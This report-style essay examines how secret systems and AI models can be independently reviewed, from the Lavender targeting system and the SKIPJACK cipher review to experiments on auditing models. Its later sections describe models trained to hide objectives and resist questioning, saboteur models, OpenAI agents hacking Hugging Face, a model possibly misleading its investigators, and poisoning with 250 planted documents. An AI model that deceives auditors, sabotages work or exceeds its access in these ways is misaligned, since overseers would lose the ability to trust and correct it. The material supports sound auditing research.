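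Fortune (2024) summarizes the officers' account of how the system worked. The military trained it on photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to recognize the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of those characteristics they shared.

Lavender's weak point was apparently its training labels. GZERO Media quotes a source who had worked with the team that trained the system as saying that some of the data came from people in the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, "who aren't considered militants." Fortune adds that the training data included some civil defense workers.

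A wrong label can affect many people who never appeared in the training data. If the data presents a rescue worker as a militant, the system will treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy and give higher scores to other people with similar habits. The software would still appear to work normally, so to find the mistake, a reviewer would have to check the labels and know the difference between a ministry employee and a fighter.

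The mistake could also distort any measurement of accuracy. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, notes +972's report that the military tolerated an error rate of about 10 percent, which would be about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. But if the people who checked the results shared the trainers' loose definition of a militant, they would have counted a flagged civil defense worker as correct, and the true error rate would have been higher.

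Human checks on the output might have caught some of this, but +972 reported that officers had approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence behind them. One source described spending 20 seconds on each target and serving as a "rubber stamp," according to The Conversation. An officer in that position may have had clearance and access, but could not judge in 20 seconds whether a score rested on a bad label.

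The Israeli military disputes this account. SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024) reported the denial on the day the article came out. UPI (2024) reported that a few days later a military spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyze information about alleged Hamas targets. The Conversation quotes the military as saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. In its own statement, the IDF adds that a standing procedure binds all its intelligence officers and that data tools make their work more precise and less prone to error.

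The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an army can have a written rule requiring an independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on one under wartime pressure. The replies describe how analysts verify targets but do not address the claim about the training labels. That claim comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check it without the dataset. It is plausible because loose labels are a common fault in machine learning, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that from the A-12 inquiry, which collected about 9,000 documents and interviewed 60 people.

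If the source is right, someone close to the training process knew about the loose labels. That person was in a position more like D'Angelo's than like that of the phone-records engineers, none of whom understood the whole system. It is unclear whether the source complained, or whether anyone outside the team had the power to act on a complaint.

### How secret failures become public

These four cases became public because a contract collapsed, a court intervened or an insider talked, so they cannot show how often secret programs fail for lack of a reviewer. If a lone engineer on a secret project found and fixed a batch of bad labels in the second week, the story would most likely stay classified, as would the record of a program that did well without an outside reviewer. A fair comparison would also need programs that admitted outsiders, since those may have failed about as often.

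The cases show that these failures are possible, and the details of the A-12 are strong evidence that officials sometimes use secrecy rules to keep inconvenient reviewers away. The cases are much less useful for estimating what an outside reviewer would have changed. Christle, for example, was right about the A-12, but the program continued for another nine months.

Leaks are also a poor substitute for review. They tend to come late, and the person leaking decides what outsiders see. The experts who criticized SKYNET could not ask for the missing details of the test, and the NSA did not have to answer them. The other side can also read a leak. Any courier who read the slides would have learned that the NSA was studying travel patterns and could have changed his own. A cleared statistician could have raised the same objections in private before the engineers ran the classifier on 55 million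 phones.

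## The record of outsiders cleared to inspect secret systems

Governments and companies have sometimes let outsiders inspect secret systems. The outsiders' conclusions are usually hard to check because the systems stay secret afterward. Cryptography is a partial exception. In 1998 the US government published a cipher that five outside experts had vouched for while it was still classified, so anyone could then test their judgment by trying to break it.

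### The SKIPJACK review

In April 1993 the White House proposed Clipper, an encryption chip that would keep phone calls private from everyone except investigators with legal authority to listen. The chip scrambled calls with SKIPJACK, a secret cipher the NSA had developed. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the system, so the president directed officials to let outside experts study the cipher and publish their opinion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 people. They would need a clearance and could not reveal how the cipher worked when they discussed their findings. Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* that six declined.

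The five who accepted had very good access. *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes two three-day meetings at a secure research center, where the cipher's designer explained every feature and the head of the NSA's evaluation team went through the team's results. Between meetings, Dorothy Denning ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, and Stephen Kent compared SKIPJACK with classified ciphers he already knew. The reviewers were plainly competent but less clearly independent, since David Maher was working on an AT&T telephone that used the chip, Ernest Brickell worked at a government weapons laboratory, and NSA staff helped to program the tests.

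The five reviewers reported on July 28, about five weeks after their first meeting. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on checking how the NSA had done its own. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The reviewers concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack, meaning one much faster than trying every key.

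They also estimated how long SKIPJACK would resist a search of every possible key. Its keys have 80 bits, against 56 for DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there are 2^24 times as many to try. If computing costs halve every 18 months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for a search of SKIPJACK's keys to become as cheap as a search of DES keys was in 1993.

Analysts without clearances could study the cipher once the NSA declassified it in June 1998. SKIPJACK scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had published *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, which describes an attack on 31 rounds that is slightly faster than trying every key. The attack rules out keys that would produce a pattern the cipher can never produce. It fails against the full 32 rounds, and nobody seems to have published a shortcut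 that succeeds. The reviewers' verdict has therefore held, though with a smaller margin of safety than they implied. Later federal standards were stricter than the reviewers' forecast about key length, and ruled out SKIPJACK for encrypting new data after 2010.

The review's scope was a bigger problem than its accuracy. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption product, had complained to Gomes that there were "a million other places" to tamper with the system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in one of those places. Each call carried a data field that let the police recover the key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected the field. About one random field in 65,536 would pass the check, so a user could generate fake fields until one worked, then make calls that the police could not unlock. Blaze did not need to know the secret cipher. The five reviewers had left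 the rest of the system for a final report, which does not seem to have appeared.

The reviewers correctly judged SKIPJACK to be sound, but they relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation and might also have approved a subtly weak cipher. Their task was also easier than reviewing a training dataset of 100,000 intelligence reports, because the designer could explain the whole cipher at one meeting.

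### The unexplained seeds

The NSA let no outsider watch it generate the numbers behind another widely used standard. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on an equation with certain constants, and anyone free to choose them could choose weak ones. To try to prevent this, the standard that NIST adopted in 2000 derived a constant by putting a number called a "seed" through a scrambling function. The function stops anyone from starting with a weak curve and working backward to a seed, but they could still try a vast number of seeds until one happened to give a weak curve.

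According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds for the NIST curves without saying where they came from. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had scrambled a joke phrase about deserving a raise and then forgotten the wording. People had some reason to suspect worse, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Outsiders spotted that backdoor without any clearance. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) reports that two Microsoft researchers described the possible backdoor in 2007, a year or two after the generator's release.

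In October 2026 an internal model at Anthropic traced the NIST elliptic curve seeds to an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had organized a bounty for the answer, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda explains why this makes a backdoor implausible. If the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it had about a billion options, or 2^30. If a secret weakness affected one curve in 2^70, someone free to try 2^70 seeds would expect to find a weak curve, but with 2^30 the chance is about one in a trillion. Nobody has worked out why the generator produced roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published.

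A cleared witness in 1997, or even a saved log, could have prevented decades of suspicion. Outsiders eventually solved the puzzle because the seeds were public, so anyone could check a proposed answer against them. Outsiders could not do this for a classified training run, so someone would have to keep a log and show it to a reviewer at the time.

### Standing oversight bodies

Some countries have permanent overseers with a legal right to enter secret programs. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records, and the office's reviewers got into the A-12 program, but only after it had failed. However, the Inspector General Act lets the defense secretary forbid an audit that needs access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, if the secretary decides national security requires it. The inspector general must then notify Congress within 30 days, and the secretary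 must explain the decision. An audit of a model trained on compartmented intelligence would clearly fall within that power.

The president can also dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

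Technical skill is another weak point, because the office consists largely of auditors and investigators. Its best-known work on AI data, a 2020 audit, examined whether the military and its contractors were protecting the data from intruders. A security audit of that kind does not show whether the data's labels are correct.

Congress has less direct access. Each year the Pentagon must send the defense committees a report that briefly describes each special access program and lists its costs. It must also give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary of defense can waive the full report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. These few members can cut off a program's money, but they rely on what the department tells them and have almost no staff who could examine a training run.

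Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has stronger legal rights. It can see anything the security agencies hold except Cabinet secrets, and ministers lack the US defense secretary's power to halt a review. The government can remove its members only for cause, but does not have to follow their recommendations. In practice, though, access has been more difficult. NSIRA complained in its early annual reports that Canada's signals intelligence agency would not let reviewers search its systems directly, so they had to trust the agency's staff to find the relevant files. NSIRA has begun a review of how security agencies use and govern AI but seems not to have published any findings yet. Its closest completed work is probably a 2024 review of datasets held by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which found that the service was not properly applying the law on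 them but did not address whether the data were accurate.

Britain has tried to fill the technical gap with a Technology Advisory Panel of outside scientists, first chaired by the statistician Bernard Silverman. The panel advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance and can require the intelligence agencies to hand over documents. The prime minister appoints the commissioner but cannot dismiss them without a vote of both houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as a prison sentence.

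Even with good legal access, inspectors could miss problems. In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, admitted to the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without the safeguards the law required. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the failures went back to late 2014. Inspectors had visited MI5 during those years, apparently without learning of the failures. A reviewer of training data could make the same mistake by checking only the files provided and not asking what others exist.

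### Cleared staff from the AI company

The Pentagon could instead rely on specialists from the company that makes the model. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop," along with cleared engineers to help the government. These researchers would almost certainly be competent in machine learning, but few of them could tell a planted naval report from a real one.

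The researchers' access is much less certain, partly because OpenAI does not define "in the loop." The agreement covers running finished models in the cloud. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, including programs that check for forbidden uses, so its staff would presumably learn something about how the military uses the models. But the company's account does not mention training on classified data or giving the researchers access to any compartment. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Those agencies run many of the compartments that a training dataset would draw on.

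Whether these researchers are independent depends on whose work they are checking. They are outside the military chain of command, so they could be fairly frank about the reports that Pentagon curators had chosen. If OpenAI's own engineers did the training, the researchers would be judging their colleagues' work on a valuable contract. They also have no published right to stop a training run. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but that would be a drastic response to a few thousand bad labels.

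Outsiders cannot easily check what the contract requires. The government has blacked out the oversight section and left the status of the released text in doubt. When Biddle asked about the clause on "minimal refusal rates," a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it came from the signed contract, but hours later withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

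The government can also treat a company's control over its own model as a security risk. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national-security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as such a risk. A judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August.

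Read broadly, the appeals court's reasoning counts against independent review, because a reviewer who can refuse a change also has some influence over the model. But the case concerned a supplier that builds and updates the model, and a reviewer who can read the data and withhold approval, but cannot alter anything, poses a much smaller risk. The ruling therefore supports using reviewers who do not work for the supplier, and only weakly supports having no reviewers at all.

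### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun giving outsiders access to secrets that are commercial rather than classified. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and in particular to own no shares in the company. A second reviewer likewise needs access, expertise and independence.

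METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and a study of internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

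Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could help its competitors. But METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A secret military program could allow the same kind of disclosure with little downside, at least where the description of a redacted item would not itself be classified.

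METR's access revealed something that public readers could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from numbers in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but it left out an important doubt. A program's written summary of its training data could easily leave out something equally important.

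METR has also criticized Anthropic more bluntly in public. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticized the size and framing of a staff survey. METR published these findings even though Anthropic had the right to redact evidence.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the limits on the only external investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

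Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thank OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and each time they learned enough to revise their report substantially, which is a good argument against one-day inspections. But the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behavior had arisen in training, which a reviewer of training data would care about most. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators would need to run every model involved themselves.

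Wijk and colleagues also had to work with records that OpenAI had selected. To check for gaps, they drew 100 random messages from a board the agents had shared and looked for each one in the transcripts. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A reviewer of military training data could similarly draw 100 random entries from the log of incoming reports and ask to see what happened to each. If the log is complete and accurate, and the program can account for all 100 entries, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the program has lost or hidden less than about 3 percent of them overall.

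The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A cleared auditor with six days and a large dataset would also be tempted to delegate the reading to AI, perhaps to a model from the supplier whose work is under review.

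These inquiries depended on the companies' good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A military program would probably be harder to audit at that level than a company, because its managers can refuse access on legal grounds without having to show that the refusal is reasonable.

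### Reviewers as a leak risk

Security officers can fairly object that each new reviewer is another person who might leak. AI companies are reluctant to admit reviewers for similar reasons, which Goyal and colleagues identify as fears for trade secrets and private information. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive items only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

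The SKIPJACK review offers a little evidence about whether outside reviewers keep secrets. All five experts knew the complete cipher, and it apparently stayed secret until the government released it five years later. That is 25 person-years without a leak, which counts only against high leak rates. If each reviewer had a 10 percent chance of leaking every year, the chance of no leak would be about 7 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be about 78 percent, so the record cannot show that the risk is as low as security officers would want.

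A better argument is that a reviewer does not need to see much. In the earlier example of planted reports, the reviewer read 0.4 percent of the dataset, while an engineer who maintains the training system could perhaps copy all of it. But narrowing access further, by halving the sample from 400 records to 200, would cut even a perfect reviewer's chance of finding a planted report from 63 to 39 percent.

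Supervision and logging help most against someone who wants to carry off a large number of files. They help much less against a reviewer who remembers an informant's name, because a log will show only that the reviewer opened the record. The objection is therefore strongest for the few compartments where a single fact could get someone killed. Program staff could remove such names before the review, but this would somewhat weaken the check for planted reports.

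Monitoring can also undermine the review. If the program's own staff watch the reviewer and keep the log, they learn which records attract suspicion and can prepare excuses or tidy up other records. In the A-12 program, government analysts had to hand their notes to the contractor they were inspecting. A security officer from a different office could watch the reviewer instead and keep the log where the program's managers cannot read it. The added risk of giving the reviewer access then seems acceptable for most training data, given how many engineers and analysts must already have access.

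### What a secret verdict is worth

The public would usually learn that a reviewer had approved a model, but not why. How much the approval should reassure them depends mainly on how often the reviewer would approve a flawed model. Suppose 70 percent of models are sound and a reviewer approves 95 percent of those. If the reviewer approves 20 percent of the flawed ones, an approval raises the chance that a model is sound from 70 to about 92 percent. If the reviewer approves 80 percent of the flawed ones, the chance rises only to about 73 percent.

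A rejection is more informative. It lowers the chance that the program is sound to about 13 percent with the strict reviewer, and to about 37 percent even with the lenient one. Officials therefore have a motive to suppress rejections, and the public may never hear of them. The design of the SKIPJACK review made this harder. The government announced the review and named the reviewers before they had finished, so withholding their findings would have been embarrassing.

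People without access to a secret system can judge how strict its reviewers were from facts that need not be secret, such as how long the review took, who chose the sample and who could edit the report. They can also check whether the reviewers have a history of unwelcome findings. METR's criticisms of Anthropic make METR's milder conclusions more believable. The SKIPJACK panel issued only one verdict and had no such history.

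The program could also measure the error rate directly. An official outside the reviewer's team could plant a few dozen false reports in a copy of the dataset, tell the reviewer that some were there but not which ones, and publish how many the reviewer caught. That number would reveal almost nothing about intelligence sources. It would somewhat overstate how well the reviewer normally detects false reports, because a reviewer who expects planted reports reads more carefully and a foreign intelligence service may write better fakes than the official does.

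## Controlled experiments on auditing with and without the training data

AI researchers test auditors by training an unclassified model to misbehave in a particular way, giving it to people or AI agents who don't know what the flaw is, and counting how many find it. Because the researchers also choose what each auditor can see, these experiments are the best public evidence on how much lacking the training data hinders a reviewer.

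### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams of researchers to investigate a version of its Claude model that had a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained it to cater to the biases of reward models, which are programs that score another model's answers during training, in place of human judges. A reward model can favor things that users don't care about, and Anthropic invented 52 such biases, including higher scores for any recipe that contains chocolate. One of the researchers told VentureBeat that the project took several months (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*).

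*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) outlines how Anthropic made the model. Anthropic first trained Claude on made-up documents that described the biases. It then used example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, to strengthen the habit of catering to the biases and to stop the model from revealing it. Anthropic left a few biases out of this later training, so they appeared only in the documents. The replication did the same with five biases, and the finished model catered to those too. A reviewer who had read only the example answers would have missed part of what the model had learned.

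Three of the teams received the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a sample of the training data. All three found the hidden objective. The remaining team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that people spend "a few days" on audits like these.

Researchers sometimes got the model to reveal its objective by making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This worked because Anthropic had trained the model to hide the objective only when it was answering as the assistant. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the technique succeeded in just 1.2 percent of attempts, while asking the model to continue a description of an assistant's strange behavior succeeded in 11.4 percent. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which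 break a model's internal activity into components that people can sometimes interpret. Some of these components became active when the model was pursuing its objective, even in response to harmless questions.

The game does not show that a reviewer needs the training data. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the lack of either could have made the difference. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

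The training data was also unusually revealing, because some of the documents openly described the biases that the model went on to exploit. A team that searched for the right words could have nearly found the answer in them. A rival navy that planted a false report would not include an explanation of what it was meant to teach the model.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings succeeded 42 percent of the time. The agents could chat with the model, examine its internal activity and search the training data by meaning. Anthropic found that the internal tools and the data search were both key to winning, which suggests that the losing human team was hurt by lacking both. The success rates may somewhat overstate the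 agents' ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop them.

### Finding hidden goals without the data

The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Before the last round of training, which taught the model to resist questioning, an automated interrogator could easily get it to reveal its hidden objective. Afterward, it almost never did, even when the interrogator had already been given the objective. The two techniques that had sometimes worked on Anthropic's model also failed.

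Sheshadri and colleagues got further by examining the model's internal activity. They found a component that became active whenever the model catered to one of the biases, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a movie. But they needed more than the weights to find it: they searched by running the model on prompts from its own training data, and they recognized the component because they knew the biases. The component also responded to chemistry terms. An auditor without the data would have had a much harder time finding it, and it is unclear whether finding it would have led them to the objective.

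For a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. None of the tools displayed the training data. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations, compared with 58 percent for the best tool. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

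The models that were hardest to audit had learned from examples of the behavior, while the easier ones had learned from documents describing it. A military model would train mostly on examples, such as reports labeled "routine" or "unusual," so it would probably be harder to audit too.

*AuditBench* also offers some evidence that the three winning teams in the 2025 game did not owe their success to the weights alone. Tools that used the models' internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, made little difference on some of the others, and slightly lowered it on the rest. However, the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so skilled people might get more out of them.

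The best tools in *AuditBench* worked partly by getting the model to produce text that resembled its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behavior from that. This technique would be awkward to use on a model trained on classified data, because a reviewer who is not allowed to see the data would presumably not be allowed to extract it from the model either.

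Auditors do better when the model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models and wrote a report on each model. A human auditor then reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours. This auditor was an expert who does similar work on Anthropic's real models.

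The AI agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The human found that evidence by reading the individual conversations with the worst scores. The saboteurs also rarely misbehaved outside work that resembled their training, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that they would be hard to distinguish from harmless models without realistic test material. For a military model, that material would have to resemble classified reports, and a reviewer without access to the compartment could not easily write it.

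In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained two nearly identical models, only one of which had learned a hidden harmful behavior, and another team tried to identify the harmful one. With language models, the auditors needed hints about what kind of behavior to look for, and training data is an obvious source of such hints.

### Varying access to the data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on the question of access to data. AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and some customers might use this to remove the safeguards. The experiment tested whether an AI auditor could tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless. It used eight harmful models and five harmless ones, and varied what the auditor had access to. The harmful training sets were difficult to spot because each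 example looked harmless by itself.

The auditor gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The table has two measures of the auditor's performance. Detection is the share of audits of harmful models that it flagged when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of audits of harmless models. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

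| What the auditor could use | Detection | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to the model, before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard test for harmful answers | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and the training data | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Questions, the training data and a harm test that the auditor could adapt | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

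An auditor that could only question the model did little better than chance because it did not know which questions to ask. One that could only read the training data did fairly well. Detection rates were highest when the auditor could do both. It could then notice an odd pattern in the training examples, write test questions that fit the pattern, and see whether the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers.

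The detection figures are less reliable than they look because Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a false alarm rate of 1 percent amounts to a single audit. When they took away the ability to run code, detection at that rate fell from 56.2 to 4.2 percent, but at a false alarm rate of 5 percent it barely changed (60.1 against 59.5 percent). The ranking scores depend less on one or two unlucky audits, and they show an equally clear advantage from having the training data.

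Suppose that one training run in 20 is harmful (an invented figure). If an auditor with all the tools approves a model, the chance that it is harmful falls from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent, compared with about 3.9 percent if the auditor could only read the data. Approval from an auditor who could only ask questions leaves the chance almost unchanged, at 4.98 percent.

These results may not carry over to people. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and it read the training examples one line at a time. It was also looking for a model that would help with weapons or crime, and such help is easy to recognize once it appears. A model that slightly underrates the threat from one navy would not produce an answer so obviously wrong.

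### Queries and computing power as substitutes

A program that withholds one resource from a reviewer could offer more of another. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how well this works by varying auditors' access to the model's internal activity, their computing power, and what the researchers call "data," meaning the number of questions an auditor can ask the model. The auditors never saw a training set, and the researchers left access to training data for future work.

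The experiments covered three audit tasks. In each, the auditor was a small neural network trained on cases with known answers, and its size was the measure of computing power.

The simplest task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this and let the auditor ask between 4 and 100 questions. Asking more questions cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a property of the model's answers, and a larger sample of answers measures it better.

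Another task was to detect cheating by the developer. The auditor sent a question to one of 1,500 small models, and the developer returned either the true answer or the model's answer to a different question. When the auditor saw only a yes or no, its ranking score stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the auditor's size or how many questions it asked. With full access to the model's internals, the average score rose to about 0.69. If a military program's staff passed a reviewer's questions to the model and brought back only its final labels, they could substitute better answers, and the reviewer would have almost no way to detect it.

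Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the models' internal numbers). The auditor learned from 100 to 3,000 conversations in which the model had either lied or told the truth. It scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer of its internal activity. Thirty times as many conversations therefore almost made up for the missing access, and on one model, Mistral, they could fully make up for it. With both 3,000 conversations and internal access, the auditor reached 0.98.

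These trade-offs between data and access are probably too unreliable to write into a rule. An auditor with the maximum data and access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had learned from but only 0.67 on new kinds, and extra conversations sometimes lowered its score on the new kinds. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, so a level of access that suits one model could be wrong for another.

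A military program that will not let a reviewer examine the model's internals could still reasonably apply the general finding by offering several thousand extra questions and a direct connection to the model. But nobody has measured how many questions would make up for not seeing the training data. The results from Egler and colleagues suggest that the number would be large, since an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can waste any number of questions.

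### Flaws that a reader of the data could miss

A reviewer with access to the training data may still miss what is wrong with it, partly because a very small number of planted documents can corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This worked at every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100.

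The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 planted documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the text used for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, according to *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that took part in the work. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the effect of a given number of planted ones.

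A reviewer therefore cannot rely on a large dataset for protection. The extra records do not weaken the effect of the planted ones, and they make a random sample less likely to contain any planted records. Ordinary testing would not help much either, because the models behaved normally unless the phrase appeared.

The figure of 250 planted documents may not hold for other attacks, however. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and the trigger phrase did not occur in the ordinary text, so nothing there contradicted the planted documents. False reports about a navy would have to compete with true ones, so an attacker might need many more than 250, and their share of the data might matter after all. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened a planted behavior, and they did not test whether it would survive the safety training that companies normally add.

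Planted documents could also be outside the compartment, in the public web text used to train the original commercial model. A reviewer with access to every classified record would still have seen none of that text. The company's own staff could more easily check it, but there is too much of it for them to read more than a tiny part.

A model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud of Anthropic and several colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard anything that is not a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before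 when asked for its favorite animal.

A reviewer could read all of those numbers and find nothing wrong. The effect also extends beyond favorite animals. One of the harmful models that Egler and colleagues tested had been trained on number lists written by a badly behaved teacher model, and the auditor struggled to catch it from the data alone.

But subliminal learning seems to be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on a popular fine-tuning shortcut, training a small add-on, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions given to the model before each conversation. In one test, a student model chose wolves 50.4 percent of the time when these instructions matched the ones used in training and 12.9 percent of the time when there were none, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model. The researchers could not check their explanation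 on OpenAI's models, where the effect had been reliable, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning works. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits in the original study were simple.

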